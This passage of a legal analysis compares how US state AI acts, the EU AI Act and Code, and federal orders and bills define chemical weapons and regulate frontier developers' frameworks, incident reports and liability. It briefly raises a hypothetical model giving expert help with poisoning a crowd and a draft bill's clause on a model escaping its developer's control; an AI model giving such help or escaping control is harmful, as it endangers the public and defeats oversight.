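The Office of National Drug Control Policy's *National Drug Control Strategy* (2026), which the White House released in May, cites the order as a sign of the government's determination. But it bases terrorism prosecutions on the State Department's designation of several cartels as foreign terrorist organizations. Crozier (2026), in *Trump's novel legal strategy pummels alleged 'narco-terrorists'*, likewise traces a wave of federal charges to those designations. Prosecutors who use them have to connect a defendant to a designated group but do not have to prove that a drug is a weapon. Del Terzo and Dunne had expected the order to add little to such cases. They thought charging traffickers with using a weapon of mass destruction would face "significant legal hurdles".

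Congress has not filled the gap. The *Fentanyl is a WMD Act* (2025), a House bill introduced eleven months before the order, would require one office in the Department of Homeland Security to treat illicit fentanyl as a weapon of mass destruction. The bill tracker PolicySoup lists it as still in a subcommittee. Even if it passed, it would bind only that office, for the purposes of one part of the Homeland Security Act, and would not define a chemical weapon.

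Synthetic opioids killed 22 percent fewer people in 2025 than in 2024, according to WBAP's *America's Fentanyl Crisis Just Took A Stunning Turn* (2026), and the White House credited its campaign against traffickers. The order can hardly have contributed to that decline, since Trump signed it about two weeks before the year ended. The White House's own Office of National Drug Control Policy dates the start of the decline in overdose deaths to late 2023.

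### Whether the order widens the state acts

A lawyer could argue from the order that the state acts cover fentanyl. The phrase "chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear weapon" is a common label for weapons of mass destruction, and the president has classed illicit fentanyl as one of those weapons. Fentanyl is not biological, radiological or nuclear, so it must count as a chemical weapon. On this reading, a model that gives expert-level help with making illicit fentanyl would be helping to create a chemical weapon.

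The lawyer could cite the president's usage as some evidence of what an undefined term in a state statute means. This would not amend the statute, which a president cannot do. Del Terzo and Dunne explain that an executive order cannot override even the definitions in a federal statute.

That answer fails in California, because Governor Newsom signed SB 53 eleven weeks before Trump signed the order, so legislators could not have had the order's usage in mind. It is somewhat better in New York and Illinois, whose governors signed their acts in 2026, after the order. But those legislatures were copying California's clause, and they probably did not mean the same words to cover more than they did in California.

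A second difficulty is that "weapon of mass destruction" and "chemical weapon" mean different things. Federal criminal law classifies a truck bomb, which is not a chemical weapon, as a weapon of mass destruction. The lawyer's best reply is to cite a statute that Del Terzo and Dunne describe, on international efforts to stop weapons smuggling. It defines weapons of mass destruction as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and the materials for making them. Under that definition, fentanyl could qualify only as a chemical weapon or a material for making one.

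The reply assumes that Trump was placing fentanyl in an existing category, but he seems to have been expanding the category. If fentanyl were already a chemical weapon, there would be no reason to call it "closer to" one. Experts also disagree about whether the designation makes sense. O'Hanlon found it plausible because of the number of deaths, but the political scientist Brendan Green told Jacobson that it was "not even close to reasonable", given how people have used the term. A judge looking for the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon" would find little agreement among them to rely on.

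Even if the order settled the meaning of "weapon", the casualty and single-incident tests would still apply. The lawyer could point out that the acts cover risks as well as actual harm. A large shipment contains enough fentanyl to kill far more than 50 people if someone released it, and the order warns of "concentrated, large-scale terror attacks". Del Terzo and Dunne consider a similar argument under federal definitions that depend on what a weapon can do.

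This is the most persuasive of the three replies, but it is about attacking people with fentanyl rather than selling it. The purpose reading already covers such an attack without the order, and the ordinary meaning probably does too. A developer would also have to foresee a real chance that a shipment meant for drug users would be used in an attack, and the size of the shipment alone is not enough to show that.

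Courts also have a policy reason to be cautious. Brookings warns that governments may weaken the controls on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons if they designate potent drugs as weapons of mass destruction. Something similar could happen under the AI acts, because a developer that had to treat every question about illegal opioids as a possible chemical weapons risk would have less time for questions about nerve agents.

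### Results under each instrument

The older American texts could cover drug sales a little more easily than the current acts can. Executive Order 14110 covered more than CBRN weapons, so a model that made fentanyl much easier to produce might have qualified as a risk to public health. SB 1047's clause on other grave harms could have supported a similar argument, though a developer would have answered that an overdose crisis is nothing like a cyberattack or a nerve agent. The 2025 New York text had no such clause. It did not require the harm to come from a single incident, so a lawyer could have added overdoses together, but only after proving that the drug was a weapon.

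Under the EU Code, selling drugs is not a chemical attack. As with explosives, a signatory might still have to consider the risk to public health but could probably give reasons for setting it aside.

The table assumes that the model's help was good enough to count and, for releases, that the harm was large enough.

| Instrument | Drug made and sold for people to take | Drug released on people to harm or incapacitate them |
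|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (rescinded) | Arguable, as a risk to public health | Covered |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Weak, and only as another grave harm | Covered |
| RAISE Act, 2025 text (repealed) | Not covered, unless the seller meant to poison people | Covered, if the developer could have prevented or reduced the harm |
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act and SB 315 | Not covered, unless the seller meant to poison people and one incident could hurt enough of them | Covered for an attack; arguable for a police operation |
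| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Not a CBRN risk; possibly another systemic risk | Covered for an attack; arguable for a police operation |

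## What developers must do, and what they must restrict

The AI laws and orders compared here regulate what developers test, publish and report, and a few also restrict the release of a model that is too dangerous. None of them prohibits a model from giving a particular answer, so a chatbot's explanation of how to make a nerve agent would not by itself violate SB 53, the EU AI Act or any of the others. Companies decide which questions their models refuse, and the laws that can punish someone for a single answer are mostly older criminal and negligence laws.

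### Reports and release bans in the older texts

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the government on an ongoing basis about their training plans, who held their model weights and how they protected them. Companies also had to report the results of red-team tests, which deliberately try to elicit dangerous behavior from a model, and any measures they took in response. The section did not stop a company from releasing a model after reporting a bad result. The order did tell the Secretary of Homeland Security to recommend rules for models that might present CBRN risks, including safety evaluations and guardrails, so restrictions might have followed. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but Trump rescinded the order before the department had finished the rule.

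California's SB 1047 would have gone much further. Before training a covered model, the developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat its tests. The bill would have barred release if there was "an unreasonable risk" of such a harm. Within 30 days of release, a senior officer would have had to send the attorney general a signed statement on the remaining risks.

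The attorney general could have asked a court to stop a violation. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations.

Even this ban applied to models, not to their individual answers. A developer could have released a model containing extensive information about nerve agents if its safeguards kept the risk reasonable. In practice, the developer would have had to make the model refuse some questions, but would have chosen which ones.

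### Duties under the current state acts

California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the mitigations it applies when a model reaches them, and its use of outside assessors. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with a justification.

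When the company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. A system card, the technical document that companies often publish with a new model, is enough if it contains this information. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the company must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models.

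Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties. They must report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and publish basic facts about each model, such as its intended uses and restrictions. But the penalty clauses in the state acts apply only to large developers, so it is unclear what happens to a smaller one that fails to report a chemical attack.

Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. An attacker could learn from a detailed chemical threshold which agents or steps are most dangerous, so the public may see only an outline of what a company means by chemical risk.

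The deadlines and penalties differ more than the definitions do. The EU row combines the Code's deadlines with the AI Act's fines.

| Jurisdiction | Who receives an incident report | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | $1 million per violation |
| New York | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
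| Illinois | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours after having reason to believe that an incident occurred | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| European Union | AI Office (part of the Commission) and, where applicable, national authorities | 10 days for a death, 15 for serious harm to health, 2 for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

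All three states also require a developer to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. This duty applies only to critical safety incidents, so the acts probably do not require a company to alert anyone when an employee reads a user's plan to gas a train.

The New York State Senate's amended act requires frameworks to describe the company's practices "in detail", a phrase missing from California's law. It also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless they file a disclosure statement and pay their share of the office's costs. An earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's SB 315 has a similar rule. These filing rules are the closest the current state acts come to banning a release, but the statement covers the company's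 owners, addresses and contacts, not what the model can do.

#### The gap year and the audits in Illinois

Illinois does not require frameworks or audits until 2028, but its disclosure and whistleblower rules apply from January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The Illinois General Assembly's final text sets no separate starting date for transparency reports. A company that releases a model in 2027 must therefore presumably publish a report summarizing the assessments it made under its framework, even though Illinois will not yet require it to have a framework. Most companies can use the framework they already have for California.

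From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can see unredacted documents, must have no financial interest in the company and must report whether the company has substantially complied. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. An auditor might find, for example, that a company has a threshold for chemical weapons but never tests models against it. The auditor has much less basis to object that the threshold is too high, because the act does not set a level.

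#### Who can sue

Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce that state's act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois and New York acts expressly rule out private lawsuits, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. California's law leaves civil penalties to the state's attorney general but doesn't expressly rule out private lawsuits, and it lets certain employees sue if their employer retaliates against them for reporting a danger.

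The protected employees could matter a great deal for chemical weapons because they are responsible for assessing or managing critical safety incidents and are likely to know if a company has ignored a test result. They are protected even if they are wrong about the law, as long as they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk.

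### The EU's condition on release

The EU Code is the only text now in operation that ties release to the level of risk. Samwald and colleagues set out a process in which a signatory defines "risk tiers" for each systemic risk, based on what a model can do. For CBRN risks, the signatory cannot use another kind of criterion instead. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level. The signatory then decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in its tests and the chance that users will get around its safeguards.

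A signatory must not proceed until the risk is acceptable. It may have to withhold the model, restrict access or recall a model already on the market. The Code's examples of mitigations include training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers and limiting access to vetted users. Signatories can choose among them, but the safeguards must be robust against attempts to defeat them.

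Signatories must also give the AI Office a Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, although the office can allow up to 15 more business days if it receives an interim report. The full report must explain why the risks are acceptable, include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and list the topics on which the company intends the model to refuse, but the Code does not prescribe those topics.

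The AI Act requires every provider of a systemic-risk model to assess and mitigate the systemic risks it poses, and following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act. The Act also lets the Commission order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These rules apply to Meta even though it refused to sign the Code in 2025.

### How a company's own definition becomes enforceable

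The state acts restrict chemical risks indirectly, through the framework:

1. The act requires a large developer to define thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but does not say where to set them.
2. The company chooses a threshold, such as the ability to help someone with a science degree make a known chemical weapon, and says what it will do if a model reaches it.
3. It publishes the framework and must then comply with it.
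4. If it releases a model that has reached the threshold without the promised safeguards, the attorney general can seek a penalty. The same is true if it misleads the public about what it has done.

To show a violation, the attorney general does not have to prove that anyone was hurt or that a weapon existed, because the violation is the developer's failure to keep a promise in its framework. If the framework expressly covers chlorine, the attorney general may not have to prove that chlorine falls within the statutory term "chemical weapon" either. A company could answer that the acts define a framework as protocols for *catastrophic risks*, so promises about anything else are voluntary. That argument is reasonable for a promise about small amounts of illegal drugs but weak for one about poisons that could kill a crowd.

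Anthropic has tried to separate its legally required commitments from its voluntary ones. In December 2025 it published its SB 53 framework, the *Frontier Compliance Framework*, which covers CBRN threats among other risks, and said that its older *Responsible Scaling Policy* would remain voluntary. The compliance framework is the better starting point for learning what California can enforce.

The first well-known dispute over a framework involved cybersecurity. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI denied this, saying the safeguards applied only if a model was also capable of long-range autonomous work, but it acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. A company accused of ignoring its chemical threshold could make a similar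 defense, since terms such as "known chemical threat" are open to interpretation.

#### How narrow the definition may be

A framework that omitted chemical weapons would probably violate the state acts, because help with such weapons is among the catastrophic risks that a framework must manage. A company whose models have no dangerous chemical capability could still explain that briefly.

A framework limited to the scheduled chemicals is a harder case, but the attorney general has the better argument against it, because some unscheduled chemicals, such as chlorine, can qualify on either reading of "chemical weapon". The company could point out that the act lets it define its own thresholds, that the schedules are a respected international list and that the act never defines a chemical weapon. The attorney general could reply that the company may choose how to measure a catastrophic risk but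 not which catastrophic risks to leave out.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 concerned "severe harm", which it defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk starts at just over 50 people, so a company that ignored every attack expected to injure between 50 and 1,000 people would not be managing catastrophic risk as the act defines it. However, OpenAI's threshold for chemical capability did not depend on the number of victims in each case, so a model that enabled smaller attacks could still have met it.

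This arrangement perversely favors vague promises, because a company that promises only to "consider" chemical risks is harder to penalize than one that promises to block all help with toxic industrial chemicals. Vagueness is limited by New York's requirement of detail and by the requirement that frameworks describe how the company incorporates industry-consensus best practices, which gives critics a reason to compare it with its competitors. SB 1047 would have made that comparison directly relevant in court, because it listed as a factor whether a developer's protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those for similar models. It would also have given an expert in CBRN weapons a seat on a new state board. The later acts dropped both provisions.

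A company can also loosen its definition, for example by raising its chemical threshold after finding that a new model exceeds it, and then releasing the model. The acts require the company to publish and justify the change within 30 days, but they do not require a good justification. Publicity may strongly deter a well-known company, especially if its employees disagree with the change.

### What the companies have chosen to write

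The table compares the published frameworks and usage policies of five developers. Companies revise these documents often, so each entry gives the date of the version it describes.

| Company | Chemical risk in the framework | Threshold for chemistry alone | Related items in the usage policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help for people with basic technical backgrounds in making or obtaining and using known chemical or biological weapons; a higher level for novel ones (February 2026) | No; shared with biology | Bans work on CBRN weapons, high-yield explosives and other dangerous materials, and the acquisition of controlled substances (September 2025) |
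| OpenAI | Help for novices in creating known biological or chemical threats; a higher level for experts developing new ones (April 2025) | No; shared with biology | Bans work on conventional and CBRNE weapons, and illicit goods (October 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale (September 2025) | No; one threshold for all CBRN weapons | Google bans instructions for making or getting illegal or regulated substances (December 2024) |
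| Meta | Spread of known, medium-impact chemical and biological weapons to people of low or moderate skill (February 2025) | No; shared with biology | Bans activities subject to the federal chemical weapons statute, illegal weapons and controlled substances (Llama 3.2, September 2024) |
| xAI | Chemical and biological weapons, with a target of answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions (August 2025) | No; shared with biology | Bans developing chemical weapons or weapons of mass destruction (January 2025) |

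Companies chose all of these definitions themselves. If a company uses a framework to comply with SB 53, the law requires the company to keep the promises in that framework, but no law required it to make those particular promises. Usage policies are contract terms that tell customers what not to do, so a company does not violate its own policy when its model answers a forbidden question. It might violate its framework, however, if the framework lists enforcement of the policy among its safeguards.

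None of the five set a threshold for chemistry alone in these versions. Combining chemistry with biology is convenient because many of the same skills and safeguards apply, but it can hide a difference in how much effort goes into each. When Anthropic introduced stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy covered all CBRN weapons, but it aimed the new safeguards mainly at biological weapons, which it thought accounted for most of the risk. If a model passes a joint threshold because of its biology skills, the company may also add protections for chemistry that its chemical test results alone would not have triggered.

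Explosives and drugs appear mostly in developers' usage policies. OpenAI's policy expressly covers bombs because it uses the term "CBRNE", in which the E stands for explosives. Chatbots usually refuse to help with a bomb or with making fentanyl because of these policies and the training behind them, not because an AI law classifies either one as a chemical weapon.

Industrial chemicals get the least attention. No framework in the table sets a threshold for chlorine or ammonia, and a test of whether a model helps people "create" a threat fits poorly when the attacker steals a ready-made chemical. Meta's Llama policy comes closest to covering them, perhaps unintentionally. It refers to the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act and so adopts a definition that depends on the user's purpose. The policy therefore forbids using the model to turn a tank of chlorine into a weapon.

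xAI's target is the nearest thing in these frameworks to a rule about answers. If a model answered one restricted question in ten, the company would have missed its own target, and if the target was part of its SB 53 framework, it could face a penalty. But the target still permits some dangerous answers, and the company writes the list of restricted questions.

### Laws that can reach a single answer

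#### Criminal law

Section 842(p) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, which Congress enacted in 1999, restricts teaching people to make or use bombs and the other weapons of mass destruction covered by section 2332a, including chemical weapons. It prohibits teaching or distributing information about making or using such a weapon *intending* that someone use the information for a federal crime of violence. It also prohibits teaching a particular person *knowing* that this person intends to use the information for such a crime. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

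Publishing dangerous chemistry is therefore not enough for a conviction. A textbook author has neither the required intent nor the required knowledge, and an AI company normally has neither when its model answers a stranger. Courts do not treat a chatbot as a person capable of knowledge or intent, so a prosecutor would have to prove that a human had the required mental state. The case would be much stronger if employees had read a user's plan for an attack and deliberately let the model keep helping. The federal chemical weapons statute also requires knowledge, although it covers any kind of help.

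Similarly, the EU's 2017 directive on terrorism requires member states to punish anyone who teaches others to make or use explosives or "noxious or hazardous substances" for a terrorist purpose, knowing that the skills are intended for that purpose.

Export controls depend less on intent. The Commerce Department restricts the export of some technical information about chemicals and equipment useful for chemical weapons, and it can impose civil penalties on a company that did not know it was breaking the rules. Published information is generally exempt. If a model gave a foreign user unpublished, controlled technical information, the department could at least argue that the company had exported it without a license. How these rules apply to model-generated text is unsettled.

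#### Civil liability

Victims of a poisoning could also sue the developer for negligence or for selling a defective product. Two American cases about books had different results. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court held that the publisher of an encyclopedia was not liable to two people who became critically ill after relying on it to pick wild mushrooms, reasoning that product liability law covers physical things and not the ideas in a book. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), another appeals court allowed a suit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers after a murderer followed its instructions. The publisher had conceded, for purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals, which made the result much easier to reach.

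A chatbot differs from both books because it responds to one person's situation and its maker can monitor and change it. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used the company's chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over the app's design go forward and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

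The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had given their son information about methods. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that he had violated its terms of use and that the chatbot had repeatedly directed him to seek help. A developer would probably make the same two arguments if someone used its model to plan a poisoning.

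Attacks on other people also raise a problem of causation, because a criminal's decision comes between the model's answer and the injury. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack by hosting the attackers' organization. The Court held that aiding liability required conscious and culpable participation in the wrong. That case concerned a federal terrorism statute and companies that treated the group like any other user. A model that corrected an attacker's chemistry would contribute far more directly, but its developer might still know nothing about it.

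Companies may also invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for content that others provide. The defense is doubtful for text the company's own model writes. In Europe, a revised product liability directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Victims do not have to prove negligence, but they must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their harm.

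These laws can cover cases that the AI acts leave out. A family poisoned with a pesticide could sue even though only four people were hurt, and nobody would have to decide whether the pesticide was a chemical weapon.

### A strong result for an unscheduled chemical

Suppose a large frontier developer tests a model in March 2027 and finds that it gives reliable, expert-level help with poisoning people using an unscheduled toxic chemical. The help goes well beyond published sources, and one attack could seriously injure hundreds of people. The company has signed the EU Code and plans to release the model in May.

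The company first decides whether the finding concerns a "chemical weapon". The chemical's absence from the schedules does not settle this. The safest course is to treat the finding as covered and record the reasons, since a company that excludes it has to defend that choice if its public statements later look misleading.

| Instrument | Assess | Publish or send | Mitigate | Can it release in May? |
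|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Apply the thresholds in its framework | Summary of the assessment by release day; internal-use summaries every three months | Whatever its framework promises | Yes, if it follows its framework and describes the risk honestly |
| Amended RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, under a more detailed framework; current disclosure statement | Whatever its framework promises | Yes, on the same conditions and with the statement on file |
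| SB 315 | No framework duty until January 2028 | Probably a transparency report by release day; first annual audit due in 2028 | No framework promises binding until 2028 | Yes |
| EU Code | Full CBRN assessment against its risk tiers | Framework confirmed at least two weeks before release; Model Report normally by release day | Whatever makes the risk acceptable, with a safety margin | Only if the risk is acceptable |
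| SB 1047, had it become law | Test for critical harm and keep repeatable records | Statement to the attorney general within 30 days of release | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Only without an unreasonable risk |
| Executive Order 14110, had it stayed in force | No set method until official guidance existed | Test results and safety measures to the government | Nothing specific | Yes |

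The company's framework matters most in California. If the framework commits the company to strong safeguards for any chemical that could cause mass casualties, the company has to have them in place by May or face a penalty. If the framework covers only scheduled chemicals, the company could claim that the model had not reached any threshold, and the attorney general would have to argue that the framework is too narrow. An employee who thought the company was hiding the finding could report it to the attorney general and would be legally protected from retaliation.

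The EU Code leaves less room for that strategy. Its CBRN category covers any toxic chemical that someone could use in an attack, whether or not it is scheduled, and the company has to justify its risk tiers to the AI Office. If the company concludes that the risk is too high, it can train the model to refuse, filter its answers or limit access to vetted chemists, then test again. Because most companies sell much the same model everywhere, American users may get these safeguards too, although the state acts would not have required them.

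Now suppose the company releases the model and someone uses it to help poison a crowd, killing two people and seriously injuring 60. If the company learns of its model's role on the morning of June 1, it must notify New York and Illinois by the morning of June 4, the AI Office by June 11 if the attack falls under EU law, and California by June 16. If the attack kills two and injures only ten, the company probably doesn't have to notify any of the three states, but the EU deadline is still June 11.

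## Whether AI laws should define the term by list, by purpose or not at all

The state acts use open wording and don't define chemical weapons, so a company that finds its model can help people poison a crowd with an unscheduled chemical has to decide for itself whether the law treats that chemical as a weapon. Legislators could have settled the question by listing the chemicals that count or by writing a test based on purpose. They could also have avoided it by leaving weapons out of the definition and counting only casualties. Most of the drafts that legislators and companies wrote in 2026 also leave the term open and undefined.

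### A list of chemicals

The argument for a list runs like this:

1. A developer should be able to find out, before it releases a model, which dangers it has to test for.
2. Anyone can check a chemical against a list without guessing at a user's intentions or a judge's reading.
3. The chemicals most likely to cause mass casualties are well known and few enough to list.
4. So the law should list them.

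The weak step in the argument for a list is the claim that the dangerous chemicals are known and few. A list without chlorine would not cover the chlorine bombings in Iraq, but adding chlorine would also mean adding many other chemicals that factories use every day. The law would then need an exception for ordinary commerce, so the definition would still depend on purpose.

Lists also change slowly. A Russian chemist publicly disclosed the Novichok program in the early 1990s, but the Chemical Weapons Convention's members did not add Novichok agents to Schedule 1 until November 2019, after the Salisbury poisoning in March 2018. The change took effect in June 2020.

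The best-known argument against lists comes from a 2022 study by Fabio Urbina and colleagues, whose drug-design system generated 40,000 molecules predicted to be toxic. No legislature could review that many, and if even a few were as dangerous as predicted, a closed list would have missed them. But a molecule predicted to be deadly may turn out to be harmless or impractical to make, so the figure reflects how fast a model can generate candidates and is not a count of new weapons.

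A list can also cover whole families of chemicals, including ones nobody has made yet, as some entries in the Convention's schedules do. Congress did the same for fentanyl-related substances in 2025, after traffickers had spent years altering the molecule to evade the drug schedules.

Developers have since emphasized known agents more than the study did. Anthropic and OpenAI set their lower thresholds for known chemical threats, which suggests that both companies expected these to become a problem first. A list would cover those threats. But general models can now run specialized software for their users, so inventing a new molecule no longer requires a research team's own system. The study is still good evidence that a closed list would miss something, but it can't show how much.

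Another objection is that a list of dangerous chemicals could help an attacker choose one. Repeating the Convention's schedules in a statute would not add to this risk, because they have been public since 1993. A list of less familiar chemicals, which experts had picked because they were dangerous and overlooked, would make the attacker's choice easier. A regulator could keep such a list confidential and share it with developers for testing, much as Executive Order 14409 relies on a classified benchmark for cyber capability. But the public could not check a company's framework against a secret list, and a court would hesitate to penalize a company that had never seen it.

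### A test of purpose

A purpose test starts from a different premise:

1. A toxic chemical becomes a weapon because of what someone means to do with it.
2. Attackers can choose chemicals that no list includes.
3. A definition based on purpose covers those chemicals and still leaves ordinary industry alone.
4. The Convention and federal criminal law already have such a definition, so a legislature can adopt it by cross-reference.

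The usual objection to defining the term by purpose is that a developer cannot see a user's purpose. A water engineer and a poisoner may ask the same question about chlorine, and the poisoner will lie about why. The Convention's inspectors can visit a plant and compare its stocks with its stated business, but a developer often has only what the user typed.

This would be a serious problem if the state acts penalized single answers, but they concern the foreseeable risk from a model that many people use. A developer can test whether its model would help someone who hid a plan to poison a crowd. The purpose in the definition is then that of the attacker in the test, so the developer does not need to know which users have such plans.

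The more serious difficulty is that thousands of chemicals are toxic, and nobody can test a model on all of them. The casualty threshold excludes most of them, since few could seriously injure more than 50 people in one incident, but the developer would still have to pick a sample and defend its choice.

If an AI law cross-referenced the federal definition, a developer could also argue that the definition came with the exception for purely local crimes that the Supreme Court made in *Bond*, the case about a poisoned doorknob. Adding "whether or not the conduct would violate section 229" after "a chemical weapon as defined in section 229F(1) of title 18" would prevent that argument.

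### Leaving the term open

The case for open wording rests on modesty about the future:

1. Legislators cannot foresee all the ways in which models might help people poison others.
2. Regulators and judges who see real cases will be better placed to draw the line.
3. An undefined term leaves them free to do so.

Even if the first premise is true, the state acts make it unlikely that judges will see any cases. In New York and Illinois, only the attorney general can sue, mostly over documents, reports and broken promises, and an attack large enough to test the definition may never happen. The term could stay unsettled for decades while each developer applies its own interpretation.

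Open wording works better when an agency has the power and the duty to define it further. New York's new office could do this by rule. In a critique of SB 53 as a model for Congress, Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that any federal law would need an agency that can update it, because Congress can take years to pass even widely supported amendments. The group wants the agency to be able to adjust which models and developers the law covers, and which framework elements and incidents companies must report. It does not mention the definition of the harm, which may need updating just as much.

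### Counting casualties alone

A legislature could also leave out any mention of weapons and cover any model that creates a foreseeable and material risk of helping to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in one incident. The law would apply to help with a sarin attack, a truck bomb or the sabotage of an ammonia tank, and nobody would have to argue about whether gas from a factory was a weapon. The EU AI Act comes closest to this, because its definition of systemic risk does not depend on any kind of weapon. But the EU Code still lists CBRN among the risks that every signatory must assess.

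Lawmakers had a practical reason to name chemical weapons rather than rely on a pure casualty test. Under such a test, a developer's framework would have to manage the risks of ferry sinkings, bridge collapses and crowd crushes, because capable models advise the people who run ferries, design bridges and plan concerts. A company could also focus entirely on the most likely disasters and never test its model on chemistry, because no clause would require it to.

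Limiting the test to deliberate, unlawful attacks would exclude the ferries and most lawful arms sales. It would also make the attacker's intent matter again, and it would still leave out accidents like Bhopal.

The best definition would probably combine these options. It would adopt the federal purpose test by cross-reference, give a few familiar chemicals such as chlorine as examples, and add a residual clause for other deliberate attacks on the same scale. Developers would get some of the notice a list provides, and an attacker could not escape the definition by choosing an unlisted chemical. The main drawback is that companies would have more to test.

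### Federal bills in 2025 and 2026

Two bills from 2025 take different approaches to definition. The *Fentanyl is a WMD Act* would in effect have created a one-drug list for one office in the Department of Homeland Security. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems before release. It refers to the risk of "weaponization" by foreign adversaries and terrorists, and that term is even more open-ended than "chemical weapon".

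The main bill of 2026 is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk closely follows California's, including its thresholds for casualties and property damage. But the weapons clause covers help with the "development or release" of a CBRN "or cyber weapon", and it replaces California's "expert-level assistance" with "assistance that is not publicly available".

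SB 53 probably does not cover a model that makes an attack succeed by correcting an arithmetic error. With that change, the FRONTIER Act could cover it, since nobody has published a correction of that attacker's calculations. But the change would also create a gap, because a developer could argue that help is "publicly available" if a competitor's free chatbot already gives it to anyone who asks. The FRONTIER Act's separate exclusion for public information, like SB 53's, does not count foundation models as public sources, but the Act's weapons clause has no such limit.

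The bill defines 22 terms and takes its definition of "artificial intelligence" from a 2020 statute. It does not define "chemical weapon" or refer to the federal chemical weapons statute. A federal court might use the definition in section 229F more readily than a state court would, because Congress wrote both laws. The federal court would also have to give more weight to what the Supreme Court wrote about ordinary English in *Bond*.

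A federal court might have to decide what "chemical weapon" means. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could order a model suspended or restricted if it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order could last 45 days on a preliminary determination, or a renewable 90 days after a written finding. The developer could demand an expedited hearing and then go to the federal court in Washington, D.C., the only trial court that could review the order. If the order concerned a toxic industrial chemical, that court might have to settle the definition within months. The developer would also have a better argument for a narrow reading than under the state acts, because willfully violating the order would be a crime.

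The bill gives a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, 180 days to set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks. Those rules could presumably require every framework to cover unscheduled chemicals. The official's express power to revise the act's thresholds only covers raising those for computing power, revenue and spending, not changing the definition of harm.

### The draft Anthropic circulated

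On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if a court agreed that the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harming more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, which leaves out chemical weapons.

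The omission is probably deliberate. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the proposal behind the draft, identifies four catastrophic risks: biological, cyber, loss of control and automated AI research. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, wrote that the draft's threshold came "directly from existing standards in California law" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). So the draft uses California's numbers but not its full list of weapons. Anthropic may reasonably think biology is the greater danger. Still, under the blocking clause as reported, the government could not stop a model that reliably guided people through making a nerve agent, however many people it put at risk, unless the model also posed one of the other risks.

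In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) points out that the draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. If chemical risks turned out worse than Anthropic expected, Congress would have to pass another law.

### Illinois's SB 3444

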